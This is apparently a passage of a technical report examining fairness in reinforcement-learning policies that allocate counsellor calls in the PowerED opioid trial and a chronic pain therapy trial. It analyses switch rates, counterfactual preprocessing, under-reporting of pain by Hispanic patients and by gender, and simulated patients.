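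An earlier trial by the same team is better evidence that patients can have fewer live sessions without doing worse on average. The trial had 278 patients with musculoskeletal pain. A programme run by reinforcement learning used less than half the therapist time of standard phone therapy, and its results for pain-related disability were non-inferior. A small group of patients could still have done worse despite this average result.

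### Do Hispanic patients give lower pain scores?

Wang and colleagues write that Hispanic Americans are more sensitive to pain but, for cultural reasons, often report fewer pain conditions. An algorithm that relies on their reports may therefore underestimate their pain and assign them fewer live calls. Zhang and colleagues make much the same argument. Both groups present this as a possibility and cite the same review of 117 studies, Hollingshead, Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues (2016), *The pain experience of Hispanic Americans*.

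The argument applies to PowerED only if Hispanic patients gave lower weekly scores than other patients in equal pain. The number of pain conditions people report doesn't measure this. A health survey may ask whether a person has back pain or headaches, while PowerED asked people who had already gone to an emergency department in pain to rate how bad the pain was. People who don't report pain, or don't seek care for it, would mostly never enter such a trial. If Hispanic people put up with more pain before they go to hospital, the Hispanic patients in the trial would be in more pain than the others when they enrol, and their scores could well be higher. Greater sensitivity to pain also points towards higher scores, because the same injury would hurt more.

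Studies of pain scores among people who already have a painful condition are more relevant to the argument. In *Ethnic differences in pain, function, and catastrophizing in South Florida adults*, Quintero, Jahn and colleagues (2025) studied 195 patients with knee osteoarthritis at a Miami clinic. On a scale from 0 to 10, Hispanic patients reported an average pain of 4.28 and non-Hispanic white patients 2.74. X-rays showed about the same severity of arthritis in both groups, and the difference in pain remained after the researchers adjusted for X-ray grade and for neighbourhood income, education and wealth. They also cite earlier work in which Hispanic people with arthritis tended to report higher pain scores, which is the opposite of the pattern assumed in the argument about PowerED.

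The X-rays make this study useful because they measure disease without relying on what patients say, but they are not a good measure of pain. Among the non-Hispanic white patients, a worse X-ray grade was not associated with significantly more pain. The Hispanic patients may therefore have been in more pain than would be expected from their X-rays and still understated it. The study also comes from a single clinic, where patients could answer in Spanish.

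Language may matter here because PowerED enrolled only people who could communicate in English. In *Does pain hurt more in Spanish?*, an experiment with bilingual adults, participants with a strong Hispanic orientation reported less pain in English than in Spanish. The researchers warn that clinicians who speak only English may hear reports that understate what their patients feel. This experiment is the most direct support for a reporting gap in a trial like PowerED. But these participants also had less activity in brain areas that process bodily sensation when they used English, so they may have felt less pain. If so, their lower scores were accurate when they gave them and would understate only the pain they felt during the rest of the week.

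Other studies find that Hispanic patients report fewer symptoms or that staff record fewer signs of pain:

- In *Perspectives on the impact of painful diabetic peripheral neuropathy*, a survey of people with nerve pain from diabetes, Hispanic patients were less likely than white patients to report stabbing, shooting or electric-shock pain. These are types of symptom, however, and not ratings of how much it hurts.
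- Nielsen, Castañeda-Avila and Lapane (2024), in *PAIN BEHAVIORS AND PAIN TREATMENTS AMONG ENGLISH- AND SPANISH-SPEAKING HISPANICS*, used records on 1.2 million people newly admitted to US nursing homes. Staff noted vocal complaints of pain for 29% of white residents but only 17% of English-speaking and 19% of Spanish-speaking Hispanic residents. Here the staff produced the record, whereas in PowerED the patients entered their own answers.
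- In a national survey, Hollingshead, Vrany and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Mexican Americans' Prevalence of Chronic Pain and Co-Occurring Analgesic Medication*, found that Mexican Americans reported less chronic pain overall than white Americans but more headaches and abdominal pain.

Averages for all Hispanic Americans may also not describe the people in the trial, because PowerED required English and so selected only part of the Hispanic population. *Language Use and Generation Status are Associated with Chronic Pain Differences* (2021) found that chronic pain among 3,373 Mexican Americans varied with how much English they used and how many generations their family had been in the United States.

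The evidence gives little reason to expect lower weekly scores from Hispanic patients in a trial like PowerED, and the best comparison of pain scores found that theirs were higher. The trial's own weekly scores could partly settle this, but Piette and colleagues break down pain by patients' misuse scores, not by ethnicity.

### Would a lower pain score mean fewer live calls?

Even if Hispanic patients give lower scores, they lose live calls only if the algorithm assigns more of these calls to patients who report more pain. This is true by construction in the worked example, where a higher score makes a call more valuable. PowerED's algorithm was instead designed to reduce opioid misuse, and pain was only one of several inputs that might predict which session would do that. Patients in severe pain may benefit most from a counsellor, but they may also have the most trouble cutting down, whoever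 calls them. Piette and colleagues do not report how the choice of session varied with pain.

The algorithm chose live calls about equally often whatever the patient's initial misuse score, which was one of its inputs. It chose them in 21% of decisions for patients with the lowest scores, 23% for those in the middle and 21% for those with the highest. These shares cover the whole trial, including the early weeks, when the algorithm was still choosing almost at random, so its later choices may have varied more.

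The misuse score is also a clear proxy state variable for race and education, though not for Hispanic ethnicity. Black patients made up 14% of the group with the lowest scores and 38% of the group with the highest. Patients with a college education made up 51% of the lowest group and 23% of the highest, while Hispanic patients made up between 4% and 5% of each of the three groups. But live calls were about equally common at every level of the score, so the large difference in scores between Black and white patients produced no visible difference in live calls.

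### What happened when researchers retrained the policy

Wang and colleagues (January 2025) and Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) both used data on 207 of the trial's patients over twelve weeks. They trained new policies on these data with fitted Q iteration and did not audit the calls that the patients had received. The only state variables were weekly pain and pain interference, and the reward was 7 minus the weekly risk score. In each repetition, they trained the policies on 80% of the data and measured the switch rate on the rest.

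Both papers compare three policies: one that uses the sensitive attribute, one that does not, and one trained on data preprocessed with the paper's own counterfactual method. The table shows mean switch rates, with standard deviations in parentheses, over 10 repetitions in the 2025 paper and 50 in the 2026 paper.

| Attribute | Using, 2025 | Blind, 2025 | Preprocessed, 2025 | Using, 2026 | Blind, 2026 | Preprocessed, 2026 |
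|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.39 (0.13) | 0.21 (0.05) | 0.16 (0.03) | 0.46 (0.15) | 0.17 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.03) |
| Education | 0.44 (0.14) | 0.10 (0.03) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.45 (0.14) | 0.17 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Age | 0.59 (0.15) | 0.10 (0.02) | 0.08 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.17) | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.03) |
| Sex | 0.61 (0.15) | 0.08 (0.03) | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.66 (0.15) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.09 (0.05) |

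A rate of 0.17 means that switching a patient's ethnicity changes the policy's decision for about two of their twelve weekly sessions. The blind policy acts only on the scores for pain and pain interference, so these changes must arise because ethnicity alters those scores in the fitted models.

For every attribute in both papers, the blind policy still had a far lower switch rate than the policy that used the attribute. In the synthetic example that accompanies the PyCFRL library, blinding had not helped at all.

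The algorithm in the actual trial was blind, and compared with the blind policy, the preprocessing by Wang and colleagues lowered the switch rate for ethnicity only from 0.21 to 0.16. They conclude that it "greatly enhanced fair access to human counselors", but the large drop, from 0.39 to 0.16, is in comparison with the attribute-using policy. The improvement over the blind policy disappeared in the later paper, where Zhang and colleagues ran the 2025 method on the trial data and it scored 0.18 for ethnicity, compared with 0.17 for the blind policy.

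For sex, the blind policy had a lower switch rate in 2026 (0.06) than the preprocessed one (0.09). Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may be unrelated to the pain scores, so that leaving it out already removes most of the unfairness, while preprocessing adds estimation errors. If they are right, the blind policy's rate would be 0 with exact counterfactuals, so part of the 0.06, and perhaps all of it, would come from error in the model that computes the counterfactuals.

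### Ten Hispanic patients

The same kind of error is probably larger for ethnicity, because the PowerED group included only ten Hispanic patients. The 207 patients in the new analyses therefore include at most ten Hispanic patients, with at most 120 patient-weeks of data. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate neural network for each group to generate counterfactual scores. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, with 1,024 weights between those two layers alone, and 120 weekly records are probably too few to determine that many weights.

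Nearly all of the counterfactual decisions behind the 2025 switch rate for ethnicity depend on what a network learned from ten or fewer Hispanic patients. A test set with a fifth of the patients has about 41 people, of whom about two would be Hispanic. For the other 39, the calculation uses the model of the Hispanic patients to estimate what each person would have reported had they been Hispanic.

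Zhang and colleagues used linear regressions for each percentile from the 1st to the 99th. This simpler model needs less data than a neural network, but its estimate of the effect of being Hispanic still comes from the same few patients. At the extreme percentiles, that estimate may depend on one or two of their answers.

The standard deviations in the table show only how much the results vary when the researchers split the same 207 people differently and train again. Another trial, with ten other Hispanic patients, could produce quite different rates, and the standard deviations don't include that uncertainty.

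Each paper also measured fairness with a model much like the one in its own preprocessing method. This may favour that method, since the measurement and the correction could share the same errors. Zhang and colleagues used the quantile procedure they propose for preprocessing to estimate counterfactual states for the test, and fitted it to the whole dataset, including the test patients. The choice of model affects the measured rates. Both papers used data from the same trial, but between them the blind policy's rate for education rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and the attribute-using policy's rate for age fell from 0.59 to 0.35. These changes are larger than most differences between the blind and the preprocessed policies.

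A placebo test would show how much of the switch rate for ethnicity is noise. The researchers could pick ten patients at random, label them as the minority group, refit the models and compute the switch rate again. If the rate for these random groups were usually close to 0.17, the rate for ethnicity would not be evidence that ethnicity affects the scores. If it were usually about 0.05, an effect of ethnicity would be much more credible.

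### How much depends on the choice of session

The switch rate counts every change of session equally, whether or not it makes a difference to the patient. Comparing the policies' estimated values, meaning their discounted returns, gives a sense of how much the choice of session mattered. In the 2026 paper, the value was about 57.0 for choosing sessions at random and about 57.4 for the blind policy, with standard deviations between 0.46 and 0.73.

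The best possible weekly reward is 6, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the weights on all future weeks add up to 10, so the highest possible value is 60. Dividing the gap between random choice and the blind policy by 10 gives an average difference of only 0.03 to 0.05 points a week, on a risk scale from 1 to 7. In the 2025 paper, the difference was 0.04 to 0.06 points. Even these figures involve some extrapolation, because twelve perfect weeks would have a value of only 43, so a value of 57 must refer to a programme that continues long after the trial's twelve weeks.

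If random choice does almost as well as the learned policy, the sessions probably have nearly equal Q-values for many patients. Fitted Q iteration still picks the session with the highest estimate, however small its lead. A slight change in the pain score, or a slight error in the counterfactual, can then change the session with little effect on the expected reward. Near-ties may also explain the high switch rates of the attribute-using policies. In 2026, these policies changed between 35% and 66% of decisions when the attribute changed, but their value was no higher than the blind policy's for any attribute. If the groups needed different sessions, and the rewards recorded this accurately, a policy that used the group should do better. With about 2,000 weekly records for training, the network may have fitted group differences that are mostly chance.

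Live calls may still matter even though the difference in value is small. In 81% of the weeks with a risk score, patients already had the best possible score of 1, so a counsellor could help them a great deal without any effect on the reward. Piette and colleagues also think some patients probably under-reported their misuse, and the programme had no objective data, for example on overdoses or unplanned hospital visits, to correct the reports.

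Under-reporting of misuse may therefore be a more serious problem in this trial than under-reporting of pain. Suppose patients in one group misuse opioids but always report that they don't. Their risk score is 1 after either a live call or a recording, so the log shows no benefit from the counsellor. If their other answers also set them apart from other patients, the algorithm will predict the same risk after either session, and the tie-break will give them the recording. As with the self-reported reward in the worked example, letting the policy use group membership would not help. None of these studies shows that Hispanic patients under-report misuse more than others do.

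### Whose calls change

The switch rate also doesn't show which group gets more live calls. Wang and colleagues describe who gets more treatment only under the attribute-using policy, which tended to favour younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. They do not say in the text whether the blind policy favoured the same groups, which we would need to know to make an argument about understated pain. We can't infer it from the attribute-using policy, because that policy may respond to ethnicity directly, even when two patients report the same pain.

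A change from the short recording to the longer one counts as much as the loss of a live call. In the original trial, 78% of the algorithm's choices were recordings. If the retrained policies also chose mostly recordings, much of the 0.17 could come from changes between recordings, which don't involve a counsellor. A separate switch rate for live calls, with the number each group gained and lost, would show how much of the 0.17 involves a counsellor.

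The retrained policies also did not account for the limits on counsellors' time. The reward was 7 minus the risk score, with no penalty for live calls, and the number of live calls was not capped. Zhang and colleagues list resource constraints as a topic for future work. In these analyses, the policy therefore chooses a recording only if it estimates that the recording will do at least as well for that patient as a live call, never because another patient seems to need the call more. So even a clear loss of live calls for Hispanic patients would not show what happens when patients compete for a scarce treatment, the concern that motivated both papers.

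The reanalyses support the narrower claim that, in models fitted to real patients, a blind policy's decisions still depend on sensitive attributes through the pain scores. The evidence is weakest for ethnicity, the attribute in the motivating example, because there were so few Hispanic patients. It remains a hypothesis that Hispanic patients received fewer live calls because of under-reporting.

Researchers with access to the trial's log could at least count the live calls that the algorithm assigned to Hispanic patients. Ten patients over twelve weeks make 120 decisions, and at the trial's average rate of 22%, about 27 of them would be live calls. If the decisions were independent, the count could easily fall anywhere from 18 to 35 by chance. A count of 13 would suggest that these patients got fewer live calls than others, but a count of 20, a quarter below the average, would be consistent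 with equal treatment. To find out whether the missing calls would have helped, the researchers would also need many more Hispanic patients and an outcome from medical records, such as overdoses or emergency visits.

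## Turning the attribute's effect up and down: simulations and a study of medical interns

Nobody knows how strongly a PowerED patient's ethnicity or education affected their pain scores, so the estimated switch rates can't be compared with true values. In a simulation, researchers write the equations themselves, so they can turn the attribute's effect off, raise it step by step, and calculate exactly what each simulated person's state would have been under the other value of Z. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both ran simulations, first on invented populations and then on simulated PowerED patients. Zhang et al. also analysed a study of medical interns in which the attribute seems to have mattered little.

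### Raising δ in an invented population

In the simplest experiment, from 2025, Wang and colleagues simulated people whose attribute Z was 0 or 1 with equal probability. The choice each week was between treatment and no treatment, and a parameter δ set how strongly Z affected the state and the reward. They simulated logs of 1,000 people over 10 weeks, with δ at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. They trained policies on these logs, tested them on 10,000 people over 20 weeks, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. The switch rates of both the attribute-using and the blind policy rose with δ, while the rate of the policy trained on preprocessed data stayed low at every value of δ.

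To see what kind of unfairness this is, we need the equations. The first state is −0.3 + δZ plus random noise. After that, with the terms that contain δ collected at the end,

$$S_t=-0.3+0.5S_{t-1}+(0.4+0.3S_{t-1})(A_{t-1}-0.5)+\delta(Z-0.5)\big[1+0.3S_{t-1}+0.4(A_{t-1}-0.5)\big]+U_t,$$

$$R_t=-0.3+0.3S_t+(0.5+0.7S_t)A_t+\delta Z\,(0.5+0.2S_t-A_t).$$

At δ = 0, the last part of each equation disappears and the groups are identical. A blind policy then has a switch rate of exactly 0, because changing Z does not change the state. With a larger δ, Z affects people's starting state, how much of last week's state carries over, how treatment changes the next state, and the reward they get with and without treatment.

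The state here is a real cause of the reward and of the next state, not a report of a hidden need. Raising δ therefore changes people's lives, and by a lot. This is the average state that each group approaches if its members get treatment every week or never:

| Group and treatment | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0, never | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Z = 0, every week | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
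| Z = 1, never | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Z = 1, every week | −0.3 | 2.5 | 22 |

That average approaches 22 only in the long run, but it is already about 14 after 20 weeks. At δ = 1 and above, weekly treatment greatly improves one group's state and slightly worsens the other's.

The worked example used this simulation to illustrate the inference route. If only this week's reward counts, the cut-offs at δ = 1 are −0.71 for Z = 0 and 0.71 for Z = 1, so a blind policy, which isn't given Z, has to infer the group from the state.

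The policies in this experiment gave more weight to later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. At δ = 1, treatment raises the next state by 0.6 + 0.3S where Z = 1 but by only 0.2 + 0.3S where Z = 0. A higher state brings more reward later, so a loss this week is often worth accepting for people with Z = 1. Solving the equations for the best long-run policy gives cut-offs of about −0.7 where Z = 0 and −0.8 where Z = 1, so most of the difference between the groups disappears.

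A blind policy that treated everyone whose state is above −0.75 would then be close to optimal for both groups, and almost nobody would miss a treatment that raises their long-run reward. It would still look unfair by the switch rate. In the first week, 25% of people would get treatment if their Z were 1 but not if it were 0, only because Z adds a full point to the state. Later, as the groups drift apart, the policy would treat nearly everyone with Z = 1 and well under half of those with Z = 0. Fitted Q iteration may have learned policies that differ from this ideal one, but we should expect a high switch rate at δ = 1 even from a blind policy that rarely withholds a treatment that would raise someone's long-run reward.

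The rewards also suggest a real difference between the groups. In the synthetic example for the PyCFRL library, Zhang and colleagues found a return of 8.588 for the blind policy and 7.358 after preprocessing. The 2026 simulations also gave the preprocessed policy a lower return than the blind one. If the attribute only distorted reports, and the reward were accurate, undoing the distortion would give the policy a better measure of need and raise its return. Preprocessing lowers the return in these populations because it stops the policy from acting on differences that matter for the outcome.

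### Other equations, similar results

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with non-linear equations, in which the immediate gain from treatment is 0.8 − 0.7S − 1.6δZ. Treatment now helps people whose state is low. At δ = 1, the gain is positive when S is below 1.14 for Z = 0 and below −1.14 for Z = 1. The switch rates again rose with δ for both the attribute-using and the blind policy. In the printed equations, however, the first state differs between the groups by 0.8 at every value of δ, so the attribute still has some effect at δ = 0.

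In the 2025 logs, treatment depended heavily on the group, which can mislead a blind regression. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues removed this problem by assigning treatment at random when they reran the linear equations with noise added to the reward. The blind policy was still much less fair than the preprocessed one, so the link between group and treatment in the logs can't be the only cause of the unfairness.

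Their main experiment has two state variables. Each of these, like the reward, is the cube root of a sum that includes random noise. This violates the 2025 preprocessing method's assumption that the noise is a separate amount added to the state. They trained on 500 people over 20 weeks, raised δ from 0 to 4 and repeated each run 50 times. The policy from their own preprocessing method stayed relatively fair as δ rose. In a companion experiment with δ fixed at 2, it was fairer than every other policy except random choice, whatever the size of the training data.

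In this setting, treatment has an immediate benefit only if the two state variables add up to more than 2δZ. When δ is 2, this threshold is 0 for people with Z = 0 and 4 for people with Z = 1, almost none of whom ever reach it. The attribute changes how well the treatment works, and again nobody misreports anything. A policy that treats people with Z = 1 less often may not be denying them any benefit, at least in the short run.

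### Simulated PowerED patients

Both teams also built simulators from the PowerED data to make the simulated patients more realistic than invented equations would. Wang and colleagues used the group-specific neural networks from their analysis of the real data. These networks predict the reward and next week's pain and pain interference from this week's scores and session. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 patients over 12 weeks. To strengthen the attribute's effect, they added a constant η to the state variables of one group. The blind policy's switch rate increased with η for all three attributes (education, sex and ethnicity).

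Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the simulator used the scores shifted by η, and the meaning of η depends on this. If they added η only to the scores given to the policy, while the simulator used the original scores to generate the patient's next week and reward, then η is a reporting gap. This would then be the only experiment in either paper that tests the original worry about pain scores. If the simulator also used the shifted scores, η changes the patient's course, and the shift accumulates. For example, if half of any change in pain lasts into the following week, adding one point every week eventually produces a gap of two points.

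The second reading seems more likely, because Wang and colleagues describe η as the strength of the attribute's effect on the state variables, and everything that follows in their model depends on those variables. But the switch rate would rise under both readings, so we can't use it to decide between them.

Zhang and colleagues built their simulator differently, with one neural network for the states and another for the reward. They assigned sessions at random to 1,000 simulated patients, trained the policies on that log, and tested them on 10,000 more. These are the mean switch rates over 50 repetitions:

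| Attribute | Attribute-using | Blind | Preprocessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.280 | 0.168 | 0.109 |
| Ethnicity | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| Sex | 0.505 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| Age | 0.575 | 0.155 | 0.113 |

The simulator supplies the counterfactual states, which had to be estimated for the real data, so the test itself adds no estimation error. The blind policy's rate for education is about the same as in the real data, but its rate for ethnicity is about half as high (0.083 instead of 0.17). Ethnicity, the attribute that motivated this research, has the smallest effect on the blind policy in the simulation, and preprocessing did not reduce it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients' ethnicity may cause too little unfairness for the benefit of preprocessing to outweigh its errors.

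That may be true of the simulated patients but not of real ones. The simulator learned from trial data that included ten or fewer Hispanic patients, and a network fitted to all patients at once can fit such a small group poorly with little loss of overall accuracy. Simulating 10,000 patients removes the noise in the test but adds no information about how Hispanic patients report pain.

The choice of session also mattered little to these patients. Compared with random choice, the blind policy raised the discounted return by 0.30 to 0.54, or roughly 0.04 to 0.08 points a week on the seven-point risk scale. Letting the policy use ethnicity added another 0.1 over the whole programme, more than any other attribute did. So the simulated Hispanic patients respond slightly differently to the sessions, but the difference is far too small for the blind policy to seriously disadvantage them.

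A more basic limitation is that a simulated patient has no pain apart from the score. The networks learned how one week's recorded scores predict the next week's scores and the reported risk. If real Hispanic patients did understate their pain, the simulator would treat their low scores as accurate. It could reproduce the pattern in the records, but it couldn't show whether a patient in severe pain had missed out on a call.

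### Medical interns and weekly notifications

The Intern Health Study aimed to improve the mental well-being of medical interns in the United States through phone messages, and it randomised each participant repeatedly instead of once at the start. Zhang and colleagues analysed data from 1,565 interns over 26 weeks, or about 40,700 person-weeks, compared with about 2,500 in PowerED. Each week an intern either received a push notification or didn't. The state consisted of that week's steps, sleep and mood, the reward was the following week's mood score, and the sensitive attribute was biological sex.

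The blind policy had a switch rate of 0.07, half that of the attribute-using policy (0.14). The preprocessing methods had rates close to the blind policy's, at 0.05 for the 2025 method and 0.06 for the 2026 one. At a rate of 0.07, switching an intern's sex would change fewer than two of the 26 weekly decisions. A possible explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that sex is only weakly correlated with mood, sleep and steps.

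If so, the causal graph predicts the low rate, and the interns contrast usefully with the simulations where δ is large. Comparing the distributions of mood, sleep and steps for men and women would be an easy way to check this explanation. If the distributions were nearly the same, the low rate would be good evidence that the danger of a blind policy depends on how strongly the attribute affects the state.

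In the simulated version of the study, however, preprocessing helped a great deal. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simulator to the interns' data and found a switch rate of 0.096 for the blind policy and 0.310 for the one that used the attribute. Preprocessing cut the blind policy's rate to 0.015 with the 2025 method and 0.039 with the 2026 one, and two simpler methods that ignore the order of events cut it to 0.017 and 0.019. These reductions imply that sex influenced the simulated states, because the methods would otherwise have had nothing to remove.

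The results may differ because part of the rate measured on real interns comes from errors in the estimated counterfactuals, as may also be true for sex in the real PowerED data. If these errors alone produce a rate of around 0.05, a true improvement from 0.07 would be hard to see. In the simulation, where the counterfactuals are exact, the same kind of improvement shows up clearly. This explanation is a guess, because the simulator may also have exaggerated the effect of sex, and the simulated training data contained more people.

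We can learn little from either version about withheld treatment. A push notification takes almost no resources to send, so one intern's message doesn't use up another's. The notifications also seem to have had little effect. On the real data, the estimated return was 69.97 for the blind policy and 69.74 for random choice, a difference of about 0.02 mood points a week. If one sex always rated its mood a point too low, the error would affect the reward equally with or without a notification, so it would cancel out.

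### What an experiment on under-reporting would need

The linear equations only partly fit a reporting gap. In the first week, S − δZ has the same distribution in both groups, so one could call it the true need, N, and say that people with Z = 0 report δ points less than people with Z = 1 at equal need. The immediate gain is then 0.5 + 0.7N − 0.3δZ, which depends mostly on need. But the reward without treatment and the next state both rise with S itself, including the part that Z contributed, and misreporting couldn't cause that.

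A proper test needs a hidden need that drives both the reward and the person's course, and a report that differs between groups but has no effect of its own. The linear setting requires only a few changes. Set δ to 0, let N take the place of the state in both equations, and show the policy only

$$S_t=N_t-\eta Z.$$

Now η is purely a gap in reporting. The treatment also lowers the immediate reward of anyone whose need is below −0.71. The researchers would know each person's need, so they could report how many people in each group would benefit from treatment but don't get it, which is the most important figure.

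Suppose η = 1, treatment in the log was assigned at random, and the policy maximises the first week's reward. The best blind policy treats everyone whose recorded state is above −1.35. Under this policy, 14% of people with Z = 1 miss a treatment that would help them, and 19% of the other group get a treatment that makes them worse off. The switch rate is 0.33. A policy that uses the attribute would learn separate cut-offs of −0.71 and −1.71 and avoid both mistakes.

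The experiment should also vary what the reward is based on. If the logged reward were calculated from the recorded state instead of the need, the attribute-using policy would apply a cut-off of −0.71 to both groups' reports, and 38% of people with Z = 1 would miss a helpful treatment.

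## Chronic pain care: what happens when self-reported pain is left out

Pain scores may understate some patients' need, but leaving them out of the policy made recommendations worse for everyone, and somewhat more so for women, in a 2024 study by Gajane, Newman and colleagues. The study, *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, tested how leaving out this and other information affects men and women. It used data from the PowerED team's earlier trial of phone therapy, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm chose each patient's weekly session.

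### Patients, sessions and algorithm

The trial recruited people with chronic back pain from two health systems of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The algorithm chose sessions for 168 of them in a ten-week programme of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches skills for coping with pain. Each week a patient got a recorded message from their therapist, a 15-minute phone session or a 45-minute one. Only 21 of the 168 patients (12.5%) were women.

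Eight features described the patient each week: how often they met a walking goal, the change in their pain intensity, how well they had practised their skills, the quality and duration of their sleep, the session number, and the patient's own ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much pain interfered with their enjoyment of life and with their general activity. Gender was not a feature, so the policy was attribute-blind.

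The change in the patient's step count contributed up to half a point to the reward, and the two interference answers contributed up to another half. The trial's designers recommended deducting 0.02 for a 15-minute session and 0.06 for a 45-minute one, so the reward accounted for therapists' time, as the reward in the worked example did for counsellors' time.

Gajane and colleagues used LinUCB, the contextual bandit algorithm from PowerED, which picks the session with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty. For each type of session $a$, it keeps a matrix $M_a$, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector $b_a$, which starts at zero. After a patient with features $x$ has a session and the reward $r$ is known, the algorithm adds $xx^{\top}$ to $M_a$ and $rx$ to $b_a$ for that type of session only. It then predicts that type's reward using the weights $\hat\theta_a=M_a^{-1}b_a$.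 Seven in eight patients are men, so the weights mostly reflect how men's features relate to their rewards.

The trial's log records a reward only for the session a patient was assigned, so the researchers built a simulator to estimate rewards for the others. For each type of session, they fitted weights that turn a patient's features into an expected reward, and added random noise. They generated new patients from the average features of men and women in each session and in each of three clusters of patients. The simulator contains the expected reward of every session, so a choice counts as wrong if it isn't the session with the highest expected reward.

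### Two findings about men and women

The parameter α sets how much the algorithm experiments. Too little experimenting could harm women in particular, because the algorithm has fewer women to learn from. In the first version of the study, published in February 2024 under the same title, Gajane, Newman and Piette (2024) tried ten values of α between 0.1 and 1. They simulated populations of 300 and 500 patients with ten sessions each and repeated every run 100 times. Values that were too low or too high led to more wrong choices, but the effect was similar for women and men. At the best values, 0.2 for 300 patients and 0.3 for 500, the two groups did almost equally well.

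Removing features did affect the groups differently. For the later version, the researchers fixed α at 0.3 and simulated 50,000 weekly decisions, again 100 times:

| Left out | Wrong choices, men | Wrong choices, women | Reward, men | Reward, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6% | 12.0% | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| Both interference answers | 15.9% | 16.6% | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| Enjoyment of life only | 14.9% | 15.8% | 0.439 | 0.427 |
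| General activity only | 13.7% | 14.5% | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| Walking goal | 14.7% | 15.5% | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Sleep quality and duration | 12.2% | 12.0% | 0.455 | 0.458 |

Women got slightly better recommendations than men when the policy used all the features, but slightly worse ones when the two interference answers were left out. Over ten sessions, the omission adds about 0.46 wrong choices for a woman and 0.33 for a man, so most of the increase is common to both.

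The difference between women and men is much larger when measured by reward, since women lost 0.041 and men only 0.012, but wrong choices can hardly explain it. Women got the wrong session 16.6% of the time, so each wrong choice would have to lower the reward by at least 0.25, a quarter of the reward scale. In the February version, the average loss from wrong choices was below 0.01 per decision. Something else probably varied between the experiments, perhaps the simulated patients, so the share of wrong choices is the safer measure.

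Even that evidence is weak. For the four sets of features that put women at a disadvantage, the p-values for wrong choices lie between 0.014 and 0.040, while the usual correction for six comparisons would require a value below about 0.008. The p-values also reflect only the variation between simulation runs, not the uncertainty from having so few women in the data. Everything the simulator contains about women comes from 21 veterans, split across the three clusters in groups of eight, five and eight.

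### Why the omission could harm women more

Gajane and colleagues leave open what caused the difference, but the simulator's design suggests one explanation. Its weights depend on the session and apparently not on gender, so the same session is best for a man and a woman with identical features. A blind policy that sees all eight features therefore has the information it needs to choose the best session. When a feature is missing, the regression in effect substitutes that feature's average value among otherwise similar patients, most of whom are men.

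Suppose women have interference scores d points higher than men with the same other features. One patient in eight is a woman, so the average is d/8 above the men's level and 7d/8 below the women's, and using it produces an error seven times as large for a woman as for a man. This error can change which session she is given only if interference affects which session works best and two sessions are nearly tied. To test this explanation, the researchers could add gender to the reduced set of features and see whether women's disadvantage disappears.

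The features that did harm when left out were closely related to the outcome the policy was meant to improve. The reward is made up of steps and interference. It doesn't include sleep, which could be left out without such harm. Whether a feature is self-reported doesn't seem to matter, since the walking goal comes from a pedometer and leaving it out did about as much harm as leaving out an answer about pain.

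The trial's algorithm also had a running summary of how each patient had responded to each type of session. The simulations left this summary out, although it might have made up for some of the missing information.

The simulation can't show whether women's answers were accurate, because the recorded answers determine the simulated rewards. It also doesn't show who went without therapy. The results count wrong choices without distinguishing between giving a recording to a woman who needed 45 minutes with a therapist and giving the session to a woman who needed only the recording.

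Gajane and colleagues propose a method, NestedRecommendation, that learns which features to use. One algorithm picks a set of features, LinUCB uses it to pick the session, and the reward updates both. They scored each set by giving equal weight to the average reward and to the equality of rewards between men and women. The method eventually used the best set every time, but it did so in only 56% of the first 10,000 decisions, even with a fairly accurate initial guess about the rewards. Reaching 10,000 decisions in a ten-week programme would take 1,000 patients, about six times as many as the algorithm had in the trial. Although the policy doesn't need gender as an input, someone has to record it to compute the fairness score.

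### How deleting a proxy can harm the group

The phone service from the worked example shows how deleting an input can create a gap by itself. Again 80% of patients are in group A and 20% in group B, and a counsellor's call is worth the patient's need minus 5.5. The service now uses a pain score, which equals need in both groups, and a mobility rating from 1 to 10. Within each group, equal numbers of patients have each rating. Need equals the mobility rating in group A but is two points higher than the rating in group B, perhaps because group B patients do heavier work.

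The pain score is a proxy state variable because group B's scores are higher. The mobility rating carries no information about group membership. With both inputs, the policy phones everyone with a need of 6 or more, which is 50% of group A and 70% of group B.

Suppose the service now deletes the pain score because it differs between the groups. The average need of patients with mobility rating X is X + 0.4, so the policy phones those rated 6 or more, who are half of each group. B patients rated 4 and 5 have needs of 6 and 7, and they lose worthwhile calls. They make up two-sevenths of the B patients the service should phone.

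Without self-reported pain, the policy scores better on most of the measures introduced earlier. The switch rate falls from 0.20 to 0, and both groups get calls equally often. The policy also meets the condition that Kusner and colleagues proved sufficient for counterfactual fairness, because it uses only a variable that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence. Only equal opportunity, measured with true need, shows the loss, because the policy calls 100% of the patients in A who would benefit but 71% of those in B.

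If B patients had instead exaggerated their pain by two points, and the mobility rating had matched need in both groups, deleting the pain score would have done no harm. Whether to delete the score therefore depends on how well the remaining variables measure each group's need. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) describes the general risk for prediction models.

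### An X-ray grade that missed pain

Knee osteoarthritis is a real case where the variable that looked neutral, the X-ray grade, was the misleading one. Doctors grade the disease from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee could explain the difference, but the grade could also miss painful damage in the knee.

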